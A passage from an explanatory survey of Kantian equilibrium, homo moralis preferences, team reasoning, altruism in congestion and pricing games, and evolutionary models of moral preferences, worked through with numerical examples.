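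For the multiplicative version, suppose the fleets catch x and y and both multiply their catches by r. The first fleet earns rx(12 − r(x + y)), which is highest when the new total, r(x + y), is 6. The same total is best for the second fleet. Once the total is 6, neither fleet wants both catches rescaled, so every positive split of 6 is a multiplicative equilibrium. With catches of 5 and 1, for example, the fleets earn 30 and 6. The smaller fleet would earn nothing if both doubled their catches and 4.5 if both halved them, but it would earn 16 at the Nash equilibrium.

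The smaller fleet does want both to add 1 unit, because it would then earn 8. The larger fleet wants both to subtract 1, which would raise its earnings from 30 to 32. Catches of 5 and 1 are therefore not an additive equilibrium. The additive conditions are 3x + y = 12 and x + 3y = 12, and only catches of 3 and 3 satisfy both.

| | Catches | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Simple Kantian | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 |
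| Multiplicative Kantian | any positive split of 6, such as 5 and 1 | 6 times each catch, here 30 and 6 |
| Additive Kantian | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 |

Roemer states that the three kinds of equilibrium coincide in symmetric games. This fishery is symmetric, but they coincide in it only if one ignores unequal catches.

The definition of "the same change" therefore determines each fleet's share of the catch. Suppose the fleets start with catches of 6 and 2. Under the multiplicative rule, both want to cut to 75%, and they stop at 4.5 and 1.5. This ends the overfishing but preserves the initial shares, so the larger fleet still takes three quarters of the fish. Under the additive rule, they move to 4 and 2, then to 3.5 and 2.5, and the gap keeps halving as both catches approach 3. Roemer concedes that the multiplicative rule presupposes that fishers are entitled to the advantage of a faster boat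 or greater skill, and that it isn't obvious why a fishing community would believe this.

### When Kantian equilibria are efficient

Roemer's main theorem is that any simple Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto-efficient. A game is strictly monotone if each player's payoff always rises when others do more, as with contributions to a public good, or always falls, as with fishing.

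To prove this, suppose all fleets catch x\*, and some other set of catches would be better for at least one fleet and worse for none. Take the fleet with the smallest catch in that alternative. If the others cut their catches to match, this fleet would do even better. So it would prefer everyone catching its amount to everyone catching x\*, which contradicts the definition of x\*. If the alternative catches are already equal, the contradiction follows without this step. Similar theorems hold for additive equilibria and for multiplicative equilibria in which every player's action is positive. By contrast, Nash equilibria of these games are inefficient if payoffs are smooth and no player is at the limit of what it can choose.

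The theorems don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The restriction to positive actions is needed because rescaling zero still gives zero, so if no fleet fishes, that counts as a multiplicative equilibrium however wasteful it is. Efficiency here means only that players can't do better within the rules of the game, such as the rule that each fleet keeps its catch. Roemer proves a stronger result for a standard model of fishing with diminishing returns, in which even redistributing the fish could not make everyone better off than in a positive multiplicative equilibrium.

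Monotonicity matters too. In the "battle of the sexes", a couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers dancing and he prefers boxing. In one of Roemer's cases, an evening together is worth 1 to the person whose favourite activity they do and 0.75 to the other. If each goes alone to their own favourite, each gets 0.01, and if each goes alone to the other's favourite, each gets 0. "The same action" here means going to one's own favourite with the same probability. The best common probability is about one half, which gives each of them 0.44 on average. Both would be better off going boxing together, which gives her 0.75 and him 1, but no common probability makes that outcome certain.

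Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple Kantian equilibrium can fall short of full cooperation if players may randomise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both always cooperate. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the best common plan is for each player to cooperate with probability 5/6. Each then averages about 3.08 points instead of 3, because the two players earn 7 points in total when only one defects, compared with 6 when both cooperate.

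When players differ, the right kind of Kantian reasoning depends on how they share the product. Hunters who divide their meat equally work too little, whereas fishers work too much. In a band of ten, a hunter gets only a tenth of the meat from her extra hour of work. If she imagines all ten working another hour, her tenth of the combined gain roughly equals what one hour produces, so she weighs her effort against its full product. This additive reasoning gives an efficient result, while multiplicative reasoning generally does not. Roemer shows that, in economies of this type, some form of Kantian reasoning can guarantee efficiency essentially only if people share in proportion to effort, equally, or by a mixture of the two.

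Roemer also applies additive reasoning to taxation. Suppose the state taxes income and returns the revenue in equal shares. A worker who imagines everyone working an extra day expects her after-tax wages and her rebate to rise by a total of one day's pre-tax pay. Taxes therefore don't discourage work, and in Roemer's model the outcome is efficient at any tax rate. Roemer recommends additive and multiplicative reasoning as methods that people could adopt, and doesn't claim that societies have already discovered them.

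### How this differs from Kantian preferences

In a symmetric game, a *homo moralis* with κ = 1 chooses the simple Kantian action, which in the fishery is a catch of 3. In other cases, the two theories predict different actions.

*Homo moralis* plays a Nash equilibrium given its preferences, which can put more or less weight, κ, on morality. In the fishery, two such agents each catch 12/(3 + κ), which falls from 4 to 3 as κ rises from 0 to 1. Roemer's optimiser has no such weight, so it either reasons in the Kantian way or doesn't.

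The two also react differently to a selfish partner. The fully Kantian *homo moralis* catches 3 whatever its partner does, and a selfish fleet replies with 4.5. With the total at 7.5, a multiplicative optimiser in its place would prefer everyone to cut to 80%, so it reduces its own catch to 2.4. The selfish fleet expands to 4.8, the optimiser cuts again to 2, and this continues until the optimiser catches almost nothing and the selfish fleet catches 6. An additive optimiser stops at 2.4 against 4.8. The theorem that multiplicative equilibria are efficient assumes that every agent is a multiplicative optimiser, so it does not cover the case of a selfish partner.

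The two approaches also differ when players are in unequal positions. Grillo (2026) notes in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* that Alger and Weibull assume each player is equally likely to occupy each role. The agent then universalizes a complete plan, such as "contribute this much if rich and that much if poor". Roemer's multiplicative and additive players know their positions and universalize a change from their current actions.

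In the fishery, ordinary best replies can produce Kantian equilibria if the players have the right preferences. Two full altruists both want to maximise joint earnings, which peak at 36 when the total catch is 6, so every split of 6 is a Nash equilibrium between them, just as every positive split is a multiplicative equilibrium between selfish Kantians. An observer who saw only the catches couldn't tell whether the fishers were altruists or selfish Kantians. Roemer shows that this match holds whenever a fisher's utility is the catch minus a cost of effort, and proves that no general recipe for altering preferences produces this match for all utility functions. The proof covers only preferences that combine the players' actual utilities, as altruism does, so it doesn't rule out preferences like those of *homo moralis*, which depend on a hypothetical payoff.

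### What counts as the same change

A Kantian equilibrium may change if players describe their choices in different units, whereas a Nash equilibrium stays the same. The economist Itai Sher raised this as an objection in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020), part of a symposium on Roemer's book. As Sloev and Lianos (2026) explain in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, Sher argued that players' preferences alone can't determine a Kantian equilibrium, because the theory also needs a morally privileged way of measuring strategies. Roemer agreed that descriptions matter, but he sees choosing one as part of the theory's moral content, because cooperating means recognising the relevant symmetry in a situation.

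Sloev and Lianos show how the choice might arise in practice. Two countries benefit equally from their total cut in emissions, but country 1 can make cuts more cheaply. "Let's all do 10% more" could mean cutting 10% more tonnes of emissions or spending 10% more money on cuts.

| | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Multiplicative Kantian, in physical cuts | 2.19 | 1.83 |
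| Multiplicative Kantian, in spending | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Both descriptions leave both countries better off than Nash play, and no physical or economic fact favours one description over the other. The low-cost country does better when actions are described in tonnes, and the high-cost country does better when they are described in money.

Some changes in how actions are described don't affect the equilibrium. Switching from dollars to cents makes no difference, nor does replacing every player's action with its square, because scaling all the actions by a common factor also scales their squares by a common factor. The condition for equilibrium also stays the same if all players are identical, take equal actions and change units in the same way. Textbook examples with identical players therefore tend to hide the fact that other changes of description can alter the equilibrium.

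In May 2026, Sloev and Lianos proved a more general result in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*. Each player has a baseline and can rescale only the part of their action above it. With suitable baselines, any efficient outcome in which every player's action is positive becomes a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. They assume that payoffs are concave in everyone's actions, which isn't true of the fishery, but the fishery still shows how strongly baselines can affect the outcome. Without baselines, every positive split of a total catch of 6 is an equilibrium. With baselines of 2 and 1, the only equilibrium is catches of 4 and 2. Baselines of 0.02 and 0.01 give the same result, because the final catches are in the same ratio as the baselines, however small the baselines are.

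Sloev and Lianos present this as an advantage because Kantian reasoning ensures efficiency, while society can choose baselines to suit its idea of fairness, whether that is the highest total or the best outcome for the worst-off. But they leave aside how players would agree on baselines. In the fishery, the baselines would affect how the fish are divided, so the conflict of interest that Kantian reasoning seemed to remove would return when players chose them.

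An agent might also exploit this freedom. *Moral Geometry* (2026) examines how a single Kantian player facing a Nash player can choose its scale strategically, restraining itself more in some situations and less in others. In *Strategy Rescaling and the Stability of Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos propose a rescaling that lets Kantians neutralise a free rider's advantage. This would keep the multiplicative optimiser in the fishery from shrinking to nothing, but an agent that chooses its scale for the payoff is bargaining as well as universalising.

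### Acting alike by sharing the gains

Grillo avoids the choice of units by comparing payoffs instead of actions. In this proposal, players count as acting alike if their actions together give everyone the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player then looks for the best outcome among those with equal gains, and they all choose the same one because each of these outcomes gives every player the same gain.

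Grillo's main example has two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is total contributions multiplied by their remaining income. At the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person contributes nothing and the richer contributes 1.5, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. At the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, each contributes half their income. The result is efficient, but the payoffs are 1 and 3, so the poorer person does worse than at the Nash equilibrium, where neither acts morally. There is no additive Kantian equilibrium. Under equal gains, they contribute about 0.19 and 1.81 and get 1.625 and 2.375, so each is 0.125 better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

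Under the equal-gains rule, each fleet in the fishery catches 3 units. A split of the 6 units leaves both fleets better off than at the Nash equilibrium only if each gets more than 2.67, so most multiplicative equilibria fail Grillo's test of mutual benefit.

Checking whether two people have gained equally requires comparing their utilities, which economists generally try to avoid. This may be manageable for software agents that trade in money, but much less so for agents whose users want different things. Grillo offers a second version in which players aim at an agreed target and count actions as alike if everyone covers the same fraction of the distance to it. This version doesn't require comparisons between people, but the players must first agree on the target, which can be any efficient outcome that benefits everyone. Both versions also take the Nash equilibrium as the starting point,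 which favours whoever does well when nobody cooperates. As Grillo acknowledges, people are more likely to accept equal gains if they regard that starting point as fair.

### Does a Kantian player think its choice moves others?

When the two fleets each catch 3 and one considers catching more, its decision will change only its own catch, even if it imagines the other fleet following. The game theorist Ken Binmore criticises a related argument as the "fallacy of the twins". According to that argument, two equally rational players must reason alike, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each should therefore cooperate. Binmore replies that even if both players will choose the same action, each must consider what would happen if it alone chose differently. The social theorist Jon Elster connects Kantian optimisation with magical thinking, such as a voter's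 feeling that her own vote brings like-minded people to the polls.

Roemer can answer that the imagined common change is a test of conduct, as on Laffont's beach, and not a forecast. The reasoning then contains no error about cause and effect, but it is no longer purely self-interested. A fleet that cares only about its own earnings and expects its partner to catch 3 should catch 4.5, so something besides self-interest has to explain why it considers only changes that everyone makes.

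Roemer has gone back and forth on whether this kind of cooperation is rational or moral. The 2015 paper describes it as "motivated entirely by self-interest", while the later theory paper calls it the right thing to do, though it says that Nash play is the rational choice in a truly one-shot game. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), Roemer admits to having been ambiguous on this question. He also accepts a point made by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, that Kant's imperative tests the principles behind actions whereas Roemer's theory prescribes the actions themselves. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) mentions another possible reading, rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that do most good if everyone follows them.

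Roemer's account relies heavily on trust. Roemer suggests that many people are conditional Kantians, who recycle only if they see that a large enough fraction of their neighbours do. If everyone needs to see some others recycle first, a town where nobody recycles can stay that way, even though all its residents are willing. A few "saints", who act without waiting for anyone, can get recycling started. Conditional Kantians don't need any magical belief, since they respond to what others actually do. The objection that Kantian reasoning requires such a belief also has less force when the other player is an identical copy of the agent, because one program's choice is then good evidence of the other's.

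### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed a rival account of the same behaviour, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and does its part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best combination is mutual cooperation, so team reasoners cooperate without having to imagine that others will copy them. The account also gives players a reason to consider joint outcomes, namely that they see themselves as members of a team.

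Team reasoning does better than simple Kantian reasoning when people should act differently from one another. In the ambulance example, each of two bystanders gains 10 if help comes, and anyone who calls loses 1. A team has one member call, for a total of 19. If the only options are to call or not call, two simple Kantians both call, for a total of 18. But the team needs a group objective and a way to decide who calls. If the objective is total earnings, team reasoners in the fishery face the same tie between all splits of 6 as multiplicative Kantians.

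Roemer replies that Kantian reasoning requires less of people. Two people may build a house together because neither can build one alone, without either caring whether the other has a roof. As evidence, he cites a one-shot trust game that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues ran with students. The first player could send money to the second, the experimenters multiplied it, and the second could send some back. A Kantian who didn't yet know her role would plan to send everything if she went first and to split the total equally if she went second. The first player sent everything in 11 of 34 games, and the second player returned the equal split in 3 of those 11. Roemer concludes that a significant number of people may be Kantian optimisers. But a team reasoner would also send everything, and so might a selfish player who expected a good return, so these results don't distinguish between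 the explanations. A better test would use games like the ambulance case, in which a team and a pair of Kantians would act differently.

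## When do these objectives improve outcomes, and when do they make them worse?

When players must pay for something they all use, a group whose members all have the same altruistic or Kantian objective usually earns more than a group of selfish players. In other games, the same objective can have no effect, weaken cooperation or keep players in an outcome that selfish players would leave. It can also raise the players' payoffs in ways that harm people outside the game.

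### Paying for shared goods

In Alger and Weibull's public-goods game, both objectives raise contributions, and they matter more in groups larger than the pair considered earlier. With ten players who all have the same weight, α or κ, the equilibrium is:

| Weight | Each player contributes | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.19 |

Giving others' payoffs half the weight of one's own achieves about 85% of the possible gain. Selfish players contribute less in a group of ten (0.18) than in a pair (0.31), since others already supply part of the good. Players with a weight of 0.5 contribute more in the larger group (0.57, compared with 0.41 in a pair), because each contribution benefits nine other people instead of one.

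The two objectives give the same result because of a symmetry in how players affect one another. Suppose all n players contribute the same amount and one of them considers contributing slightly more. Let D be the effect on its own payoff and E the effect on each other player's payoff, per unit of extra contribution. An altruist values the change at

D + α(n − 1)E.

A moralist ignores what the others would receive, but it imagines each of them copying the change with probability κ. Every copy would benefit the moralist by E, so it values the change at

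D + κ(n − 1)E.

The altruist counts the benefit its contribution gives the others, while the moralist counts the benefit it would receive if the others contributed as it does. These benefits are equal when everyone is in the same position, so with α = κ both players choose the same contribution, the one at which the expression is zero.

The expression also shows that neither kind of player contributes too much. Players stop increasing their contributions where D = −α(n − 1)E. If everyone then contributed slightly more, each player would gain D + (n − 1)E = (1 − α)(n − 1)E. This is positive for any α below 1, so the group still contributes less than is best for it, and more concern would help. By the same argument with E negative, partly altruistic fishing fleets still catch slightly too much.

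The match can fail for large changes, because a moralist imagines the others making the same change. If one player's effort makes another's more productive, a large joint change may look worthwhile to a moralist even when a small one doesn't. An altruist considers only its own change, so it doesn't have this reason to make a large one.

### Choosing between a good convention and a bad one

Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new data format. If both choose the new format, each gets 2 points. If both choose the old one, each gets 1, and if their formats differ, both get 0. Both choosing the old format is an equilibrium between selfish agents, because an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0.

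Altruism doesn't change the agents' choices in this game. Both agents always get the same payoff, so an altruist's objective is 1 + α times its own payoff. If an altruist expects its partner to use the old format, its objective is 1 + α if it does the same and 0 if it switches, so it stays with the old format even at α = 1. The agents are stuck because each expects the other to use the old format, and altruism doesn't change that expectation.

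If a moralist expects its partner to use the old format, it values staying with that format at 1 and switching at (1 − κ)·0 + κ·2 = 2κ. It therefore switches if κ is above 1/2, and mutual use of the old format is then no longer an equilibrium. Mutual use of the new format is an equilibrium at every κ, because a moralist whose partner uses the new format values staying with it at 2 and switching back at κ. Alger and Weibull prove the general version for any number of players. If each match on the good option is worth a and each match on the bad one is worth b, morality removes the bad equilibrium when κ exceeds b/a.

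Selfish agents and altruists have a third equilibrium, in which each agent picks the new format with probability 1/3 and earns 0.67 on average. Any positive κ removes this equilibrium. A moralist considers what would happen if both agents used the same mixture. Two agents who randomise will often fail to match, so the moralist always prefers to commit to one format.

Morality helps here only if the partner switches too. Bomze, Schachinger and Weibull (2018) use the same payoffs in *Does moral play equilibrate?* to show that if a moralist switches and the partner stays with the worse option, both get nothing.

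In a large population of agents with different degrees of morality, the switch can happen step by step. With these payoffs, an agent changes to the new format once the share of others using it exceeds (1 − 2κ)/(3(1 − κ)). That share is 33% for a selfish agent, 22% for one with κ = 0.25, and zero once κ reaches 1/2. A few strict moralists switch first, which may raise the share enough for the next most moral agents to switch, and so on. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, the new option is four times as good as the old. If a fifth of the population has κ of at least 0.25, these agents switch even when no one else has, and the rest then follow even if they are entirely selfish. Altruists can't start this process because their threshold is the same as a selfish agent's, 33% in the first example and 20% in the second.

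### Threats from soft-hearted players

Even selfish players may cooperate when they meet repeatedly, because they fear losing future cooperation. The standard threat is "grim trigger", under which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Whether this threat deters defection depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

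In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a little altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain. A selfish player who defects immediately gains 2 points and then loses 2 in every later round, so the threat of those losses deters it if δ is at least 0.5. An altruist with α = 0.2 values mutual cooperation at 3.6, defecting on a cooperator at 5 and mutual defection at 1.2. It gains only 1.4 from defecting and then loses 2.4 per round, so a δ of 0.37 is enough.

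Grim trigger requires players to keep defecting against a defector, but the earlier thresholds show that an altruist with α above 1/4 would rather cooperate with one, so its threat to defect is not credible. Without a threat, an altruist cooperates with a cooperator only once α reaches 2/3. Between these two values, grim trigger fails however patient the players are. Moralists limited to the two actions have a similar gap between κ = 1/3 and κ = 1/2.

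| Weight | δ that altruists need | δ that moralists need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | grim trigger fails | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | grim trigger fails | grim trigger fails |
| 0.6 | grim trigger fails | no threat needed |
| 0.7 | no threat needed | no threat needed |

The altruists' gap comes from one of Alger and Weibull's examples, where the payoffs are double these. They also state that moralists escape the gap in games of this kind, but this contradicts their own thresholds. At κ = 0.4, a moralist values defecting on a cooperator at 3.4 and cooperating at 3, so it still needs the threat of defection to keep it cooperating. It also values cooperating with a defector at 1.2 and defecting at 1, so it would not carry out that threat itself.

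The gap depends on the use of grim trigger, and Alger and Weibull do not consider other strategies. A different threat removes it. Suppose two altruists with α = 0.5 agree that if one of them defects, that player must cooperate from then on while the other defects. Both would carry this out, because altruists with this weight prefer to cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator. By its own valuation, a player who breaks the agreement gains 0.5 once and then loses 2 per round, so a δ of 0.2 is enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 0.5 for selfish players. But the agents must agree in advance to punish only the player who defected first, and they must be able to detect who that was.

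In repeated games, the designer of a moralist must also decide whether the agent universalizes each action or its whole strategy. This choice can matter, although Alger and Weibull argue that it doesn't because payoffs add up over the rounds. It makes no difference for the departures from grim trigger considered here, but it does for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose the opponent always defects. If everyone used tit-for-tat, everyone would get 3 in every round. If everyone took the actions that tit-for-tat takes against this opponent, everyone would get 3 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. A moralist that universalizes strategies therefore values tit-for-tat much more highly than one that universalizes actions.

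### When failure hurts less

Altruism also reduces the damage when cooperation breaks down, which helps the players directly but weakens their reason to cooperate. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark showed this in 1988 with a sharing game that Alger and Weibull extend to moralists. Each of two players owns one unit of a different good, keeps part of it and gives the rest away. In the numerical example, a player's payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount it keeps and the amount it receives, and each must give away at least 0.01 units. Equal sharing is best and gives each player a payoff of 0.71. The players sustain it by threatening to revert permanently to the equilibrium of the single-round game if either stops sharing equally.

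| Weight | Payoff per round if sharing breaks down | δ that altruists need | δ that moralists need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

When sharing breaks down, selfish players keep 99% of their own good. This outcome is so bad for them that even impatient players keep sharing to avoid it. Players with an altruistic weight of 1/9 keep 90% and do much better, so the threat of a breakdown deters them less. They are also less tempted to break the agreement, but in this game the weaker punishment has the larger effect, so sharing is harder to sustain.

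Whether altruists or selfish players end up better off depends on how patient they are (δ). At δ = 0.3, selfish players can sustain equal sharing and get 0.71. Altruists with a weight of 1/9 can't, and may get as little as 0.55 if they fail to agree on something in between. At δ = 0.2, neither group can sustain equal sharing, and the same altruists get at least 0.55 while selfish players may get only 0.32. A weight of 0.5 guarantees 97% of the best payoff without any agreement. Full altruists need no threat to share equally, because they gain nothing by keeping more than half. Altruism therefore does the most harm when the weight is small and the players are patient enough to cooperate out of self-interest.

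Altruism can distort choices over time even without an agreement to protect. Alger and Weibull cite earlier work by Weibull and Assar Lindbeck on people who save for old age and know that they care about each other. Each saves too little because each expects the other to help if the money runs out. Both would be better off if they could commit not to help.

### Congestion and the price of anarchy

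The games so far have had few equilibria, which makes them easy to compare. A road network or computing cluster may have many, and computer scientists often look at the worst. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any outcome, taking the largest ratio across all games in a given class. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

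In a linear congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. The price of anarchy is 2.5 for selfish players, so in the worst case they suffer two and a half times the necessary delay. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that if every player has altruism α, the price is at most

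(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

This bound rises with α, to 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives a three-player example that reaches the bound exactly.

In the example for α = 0.5, each of three players can take a short route, with one main link and one side link, or a long route, with two main links and one side link. Delay is 1.5 per user on a main link and 1 per user on a side link. If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a link and each player has a delay of 2.5. If all three take their long routes, every main link has two users and each player has a delay of 7.

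Now suppose all three players are on long routes and one considers switching to its short route. Switching would cut its own delay by 0.5 but raise the others' combined delay by 1, because it would move onto links they are using. A selfish player would switch anyway. The other two would then gain by switching as well, and all three would end up on short routes. An altruist with α = 0.5 gives the harm of 1 half weight, which cancels its gain of 0.5, so it has no reason to switch. The total delay can therefore stay at 21 when it could be 7.5.

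The problem is worse when players share fixed costs. Suppose ten players can use either of two facilities, one costing 1 in total and the other 20, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 2. A player who left would pay 1, but the other nine would together pay 2 more to cover its share. An altruist with α = 0.5 again sees no net benefit in leaving, so the group can keep paying 20 in total when it could pay 1. For n players the price of anarchy is n/(1 − α), which grows without bound as α approaches 1.

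| Class of game | Price of anarchy, selfish | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Cost sharing, ten players | 10 | 20 | unlimited |
| Linear congestion, each player picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Altruism makes no difference to the worst case in the utility games of the last row, where players choose facilities to build or use and each addition is worth less the more the others have provided. It does help in the third row. For example, two drivers might each choose between a road whose delay equals the number of drivers on it and one whose delay is always 2. If both take the first road, each has a delay of 2. Neither gains by switching, so selfish drivers may stay, for a total delay of 4. But switching would cut the other driver's delay to 1, so a driver with any positive α switches, and the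 total falls to 3.

In the examples where altruism does harm, the first player to move towards the better outcome makes things worse for the others until they follow. An altruist gives weight to that temporary harm and so does not move. When the first move helps the others at once, as on the two roads, altruism leads to the improvement. Chen and colleagues explain the rising bounds similarly, arguing that a change of strategy may affect many other players and that altruists care more about those effects, so more outcomes can be stable.

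The theorems don't cover moralists, but in the cost-sharing example moralists leave the expensive facility. A moralist who stays there pays 2, whether or not everyone else does the same. If it leaves, it pays 1, or 0.1 if everyone else leaves too, so it leaves at any κ. The example has the same structure as the data-format problem, in which no altruist wants to be the first to abandon a bad convention.

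These bounds describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, and a particular network may do much better. The best equilibrium improves with altruism. In linear congestion games, its total cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.33 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. With cost sharing among ten players, the bound falls from 2.93 to 1.96 to 1 at the same values of α. Altruism is therefore safer when the designer can also steer the agents to a good starting point, for example by recommending routes, than when the agents are left to find an equilibrium themselves.

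Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level doesn't reveal this danger, and they show that the level is unrelated to both the price of anarchy and the price of stability. The three-player game has a selfishness level of 0 because selfish players are already in equilibrium when they all take their short routes, but altruists can still get stuck in that game.

Chen and colleagues show that their general bounds still apply to learning agents that may never settle on an equilibrium, provided that, on average, no agent would have done much better by sticking to any single strategy. By contrast, the benefit in the third row holds only for equilibria without randomisation. If ten players each pick one of ten identical machines at random, they are in equilibrium at every level of altruism, but their expected total delay is 19 instead of the best possible 10.

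### When moralists have no equilibrium

In a finite game where players may randomise, selfish players and altruists always have at least one equilibrium, but moralists may have none. Bomze and colleagues show the result about moralists with a version of rock-paper-scissors. In one case that fits their conditions, a win is worth 1.5, a tie 1 and a loss 0. Selfish players choose each action a third of the time and average 0.83.

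A moralist dislikes that plan. If both players randomise, sometimes one wins and the other loses, for a total payoff of 1.5, whereas players who take the same action tie, for a total of 2. Any positive κ therefore makes some single action better than every mixture. But no single action is stable either. Against rock, a moralist values rock at 1 and paper at (1 − κ)·1.5 + κ, which is more than 1 unless κ = 1. The same holds for the other two actions, so two equally moral players with κ strictly between 0 and 1 have no equilibrium, pure or mixed.

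The theory then doesn't predict how the agents will fare. If they take turns adjusting to each other, one always beats the other and they average 0.75 each, which is less than selfish players get. If they start with the same action and always adjust at the same time, they tie in every round and get 1 each. A designer would therefore have to specify how the agents adjust, in addition to their objective.

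The problem does not arise in every game. Two equally moral players always have a symmetric equilibrium in a symmetric game with two actions each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, partly moral players behave exactly like selfish ones. Bomze and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists whenever the players' joint payoff from using the same mixture of actions is a concave function of that mixture. Roughly, this means that if the players blend two mixtures, their joint payoff is at least the average of what the two mixtures would give separately.

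Altruists can face a milder version of this difficulty if they can't randomise. Hoefer and Skopalik find in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that congestion games with altruistic players often have no equilibrium in pure strategies, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But if each delay is a constant plus a fixed amount per user, a pure equilibrium always exists, and players who improve their choices one at a time will reach one.

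### Kind sellers and their customers

Altruism between competing firms can make them act like a cartel, because it doesn't extend to their customers. The market in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* shows how large this effect can be. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Calvano and colleagues introduced this kind of market in 2020 to study collusion between pricing algorithms, and other researchers later used it with language models.

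Each seller pays 1 per unit, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100·e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Seller 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator represents people who buy from neither.

Suppose both charge p, and let s be each seller's share of the 100 potential buyers. If one seller raises its price slightly, then for each unit it sells and each unit of price increase, it gains 1 in revenue and loses 4(1 − s) sales, each worth p − 1 to it. Its rival picks up 4s of those sales. An altruistic seller therefore stops raising its price when

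1 − 4(p − 1)(1 − s) + α·4(p − 1)s = 0,

which gives

p = 1 + 1/(4[1 − (1 + α)s]).

The share s depends on p, so the price has to be found numerically. A moralist with κ = α reaches the same symmetric price, by the argument about shared goods. It ignores its rival's profit but gives weight to what it would earn if both sellers charged more.

| Weight, altruistic or Kantian | Price | Profit of both sellers together | Buyers' surplus |
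|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 61.4 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 |

At a weight of 0.5, the sellers gain 16.8 and the buyers lose 21.6 in surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them beyond the price. The market as a whole is therefore worse off. At a weight of 1, the sellers charge the full monopoly price without communicating. From the sellers' side, this looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they cooperate by keeping prices high instead of defecting by lowering them. Competition law exists largely to prevent that cooperation.

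Sellers' concern for one another still raises prices when there are more sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* uses a market with four sellers and otherwise the same demand, where the selfish price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Applying the same condition to four sellers with a weight of 0.5 gives a price of about 1.61, which is 21% above the selfish price, compared with 16% for two sellers. The increase is larger because each seller has three rivals to care about instead of one, and because competition among four selfish sellers keeps the starting price lower.

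The result reverses if the altruism extends to the buyers. A seller that gives its rival's profit and the buyers' surplus a weight of 0.5 each charges about 1.44, slightly less than a selfish seller. At a weight of 1 it sells at cost. A moralist has no equally simple way to include the buyers, because they don't set prices and so can't "do the same". The moralist would have to universalize a complete plan covering both roles, as in the earlier games between players in unequal positions.

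## Why do evolutionary models favour a partly Kantian agent, and does the result hold?

No fixed amount of altruism or Kantian morality does best in every game. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if individuals acted on them and reproduced according to what they earned. Their 2013 theorem favours one member of the *homo moralis* family, whose degree of morality κ equals the probability that an individual of a rare type meets another of the same type. Critics dispute whether the theorem shows that Kantian preferences have any real advantage over altruistic ones.

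### How selection acts on preferences

The theorem follows the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Individuals inherit a utility function, rather than a strategy as in classic evolutionary game theory, and choose whichever strategy it ranks highest. Their strategies determine their material payoffs, and types with higher payoffs become more common, so a preference can spread only through the behaviour it produces.

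Members of a very large population meet in pairs to play the same symmetric game. Almost any preference may appear, including selfishness, altruism, spite, Kantian morality or a fixed attachment to one action. At first everybody has the same preference. A few newcomers with a different preference then arrive, and the question is whether they earn more than the residents.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that players can't see their partner's type, meaning the partner's preferences, although they know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it. The second is that matching may be assortative. When newcomers are very rare, each of them meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ, while residents almost always meet one another. With random matching, σ is 0.

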